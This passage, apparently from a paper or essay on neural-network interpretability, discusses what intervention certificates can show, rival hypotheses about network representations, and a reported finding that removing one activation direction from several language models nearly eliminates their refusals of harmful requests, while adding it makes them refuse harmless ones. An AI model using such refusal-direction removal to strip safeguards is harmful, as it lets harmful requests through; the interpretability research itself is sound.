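A certificate covers only the claim the researchers tested. It can rule out luck as the reason for a high success rate, but it can't show that the intervention reveals what the network normally does. The misleading maps for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. At that rate, certifying that one of them works more than 90% of the time could take as few as 95 trials on average.

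Testing against one named rival also does not rule out the others. After ruling out the rule with 2, 3 and 5, an evaluator still has to consider the rule that adds 7, then the one that adds 11, and so on. Sorting inputs can suggest a rival nobody had considered, but only if some inputs or interventions reveal a difference.

Researchers could sometimes test rival accounts of what a network represents. In five of the language models, He, Wu and colleagues found a direction in the activations that controls whether the model refuses a request. Removing it cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. Adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. The direction might represent "this request is harmful" or only "refuse". To distinguish these readings, researchers could add the direction and ask the model whether a harmless request is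 harmful, without asking it to carry out the request.

No similar experiment would settle whether the prime network misrepresents 49, because the three views agree on how the network works and disagree only about what determines content.
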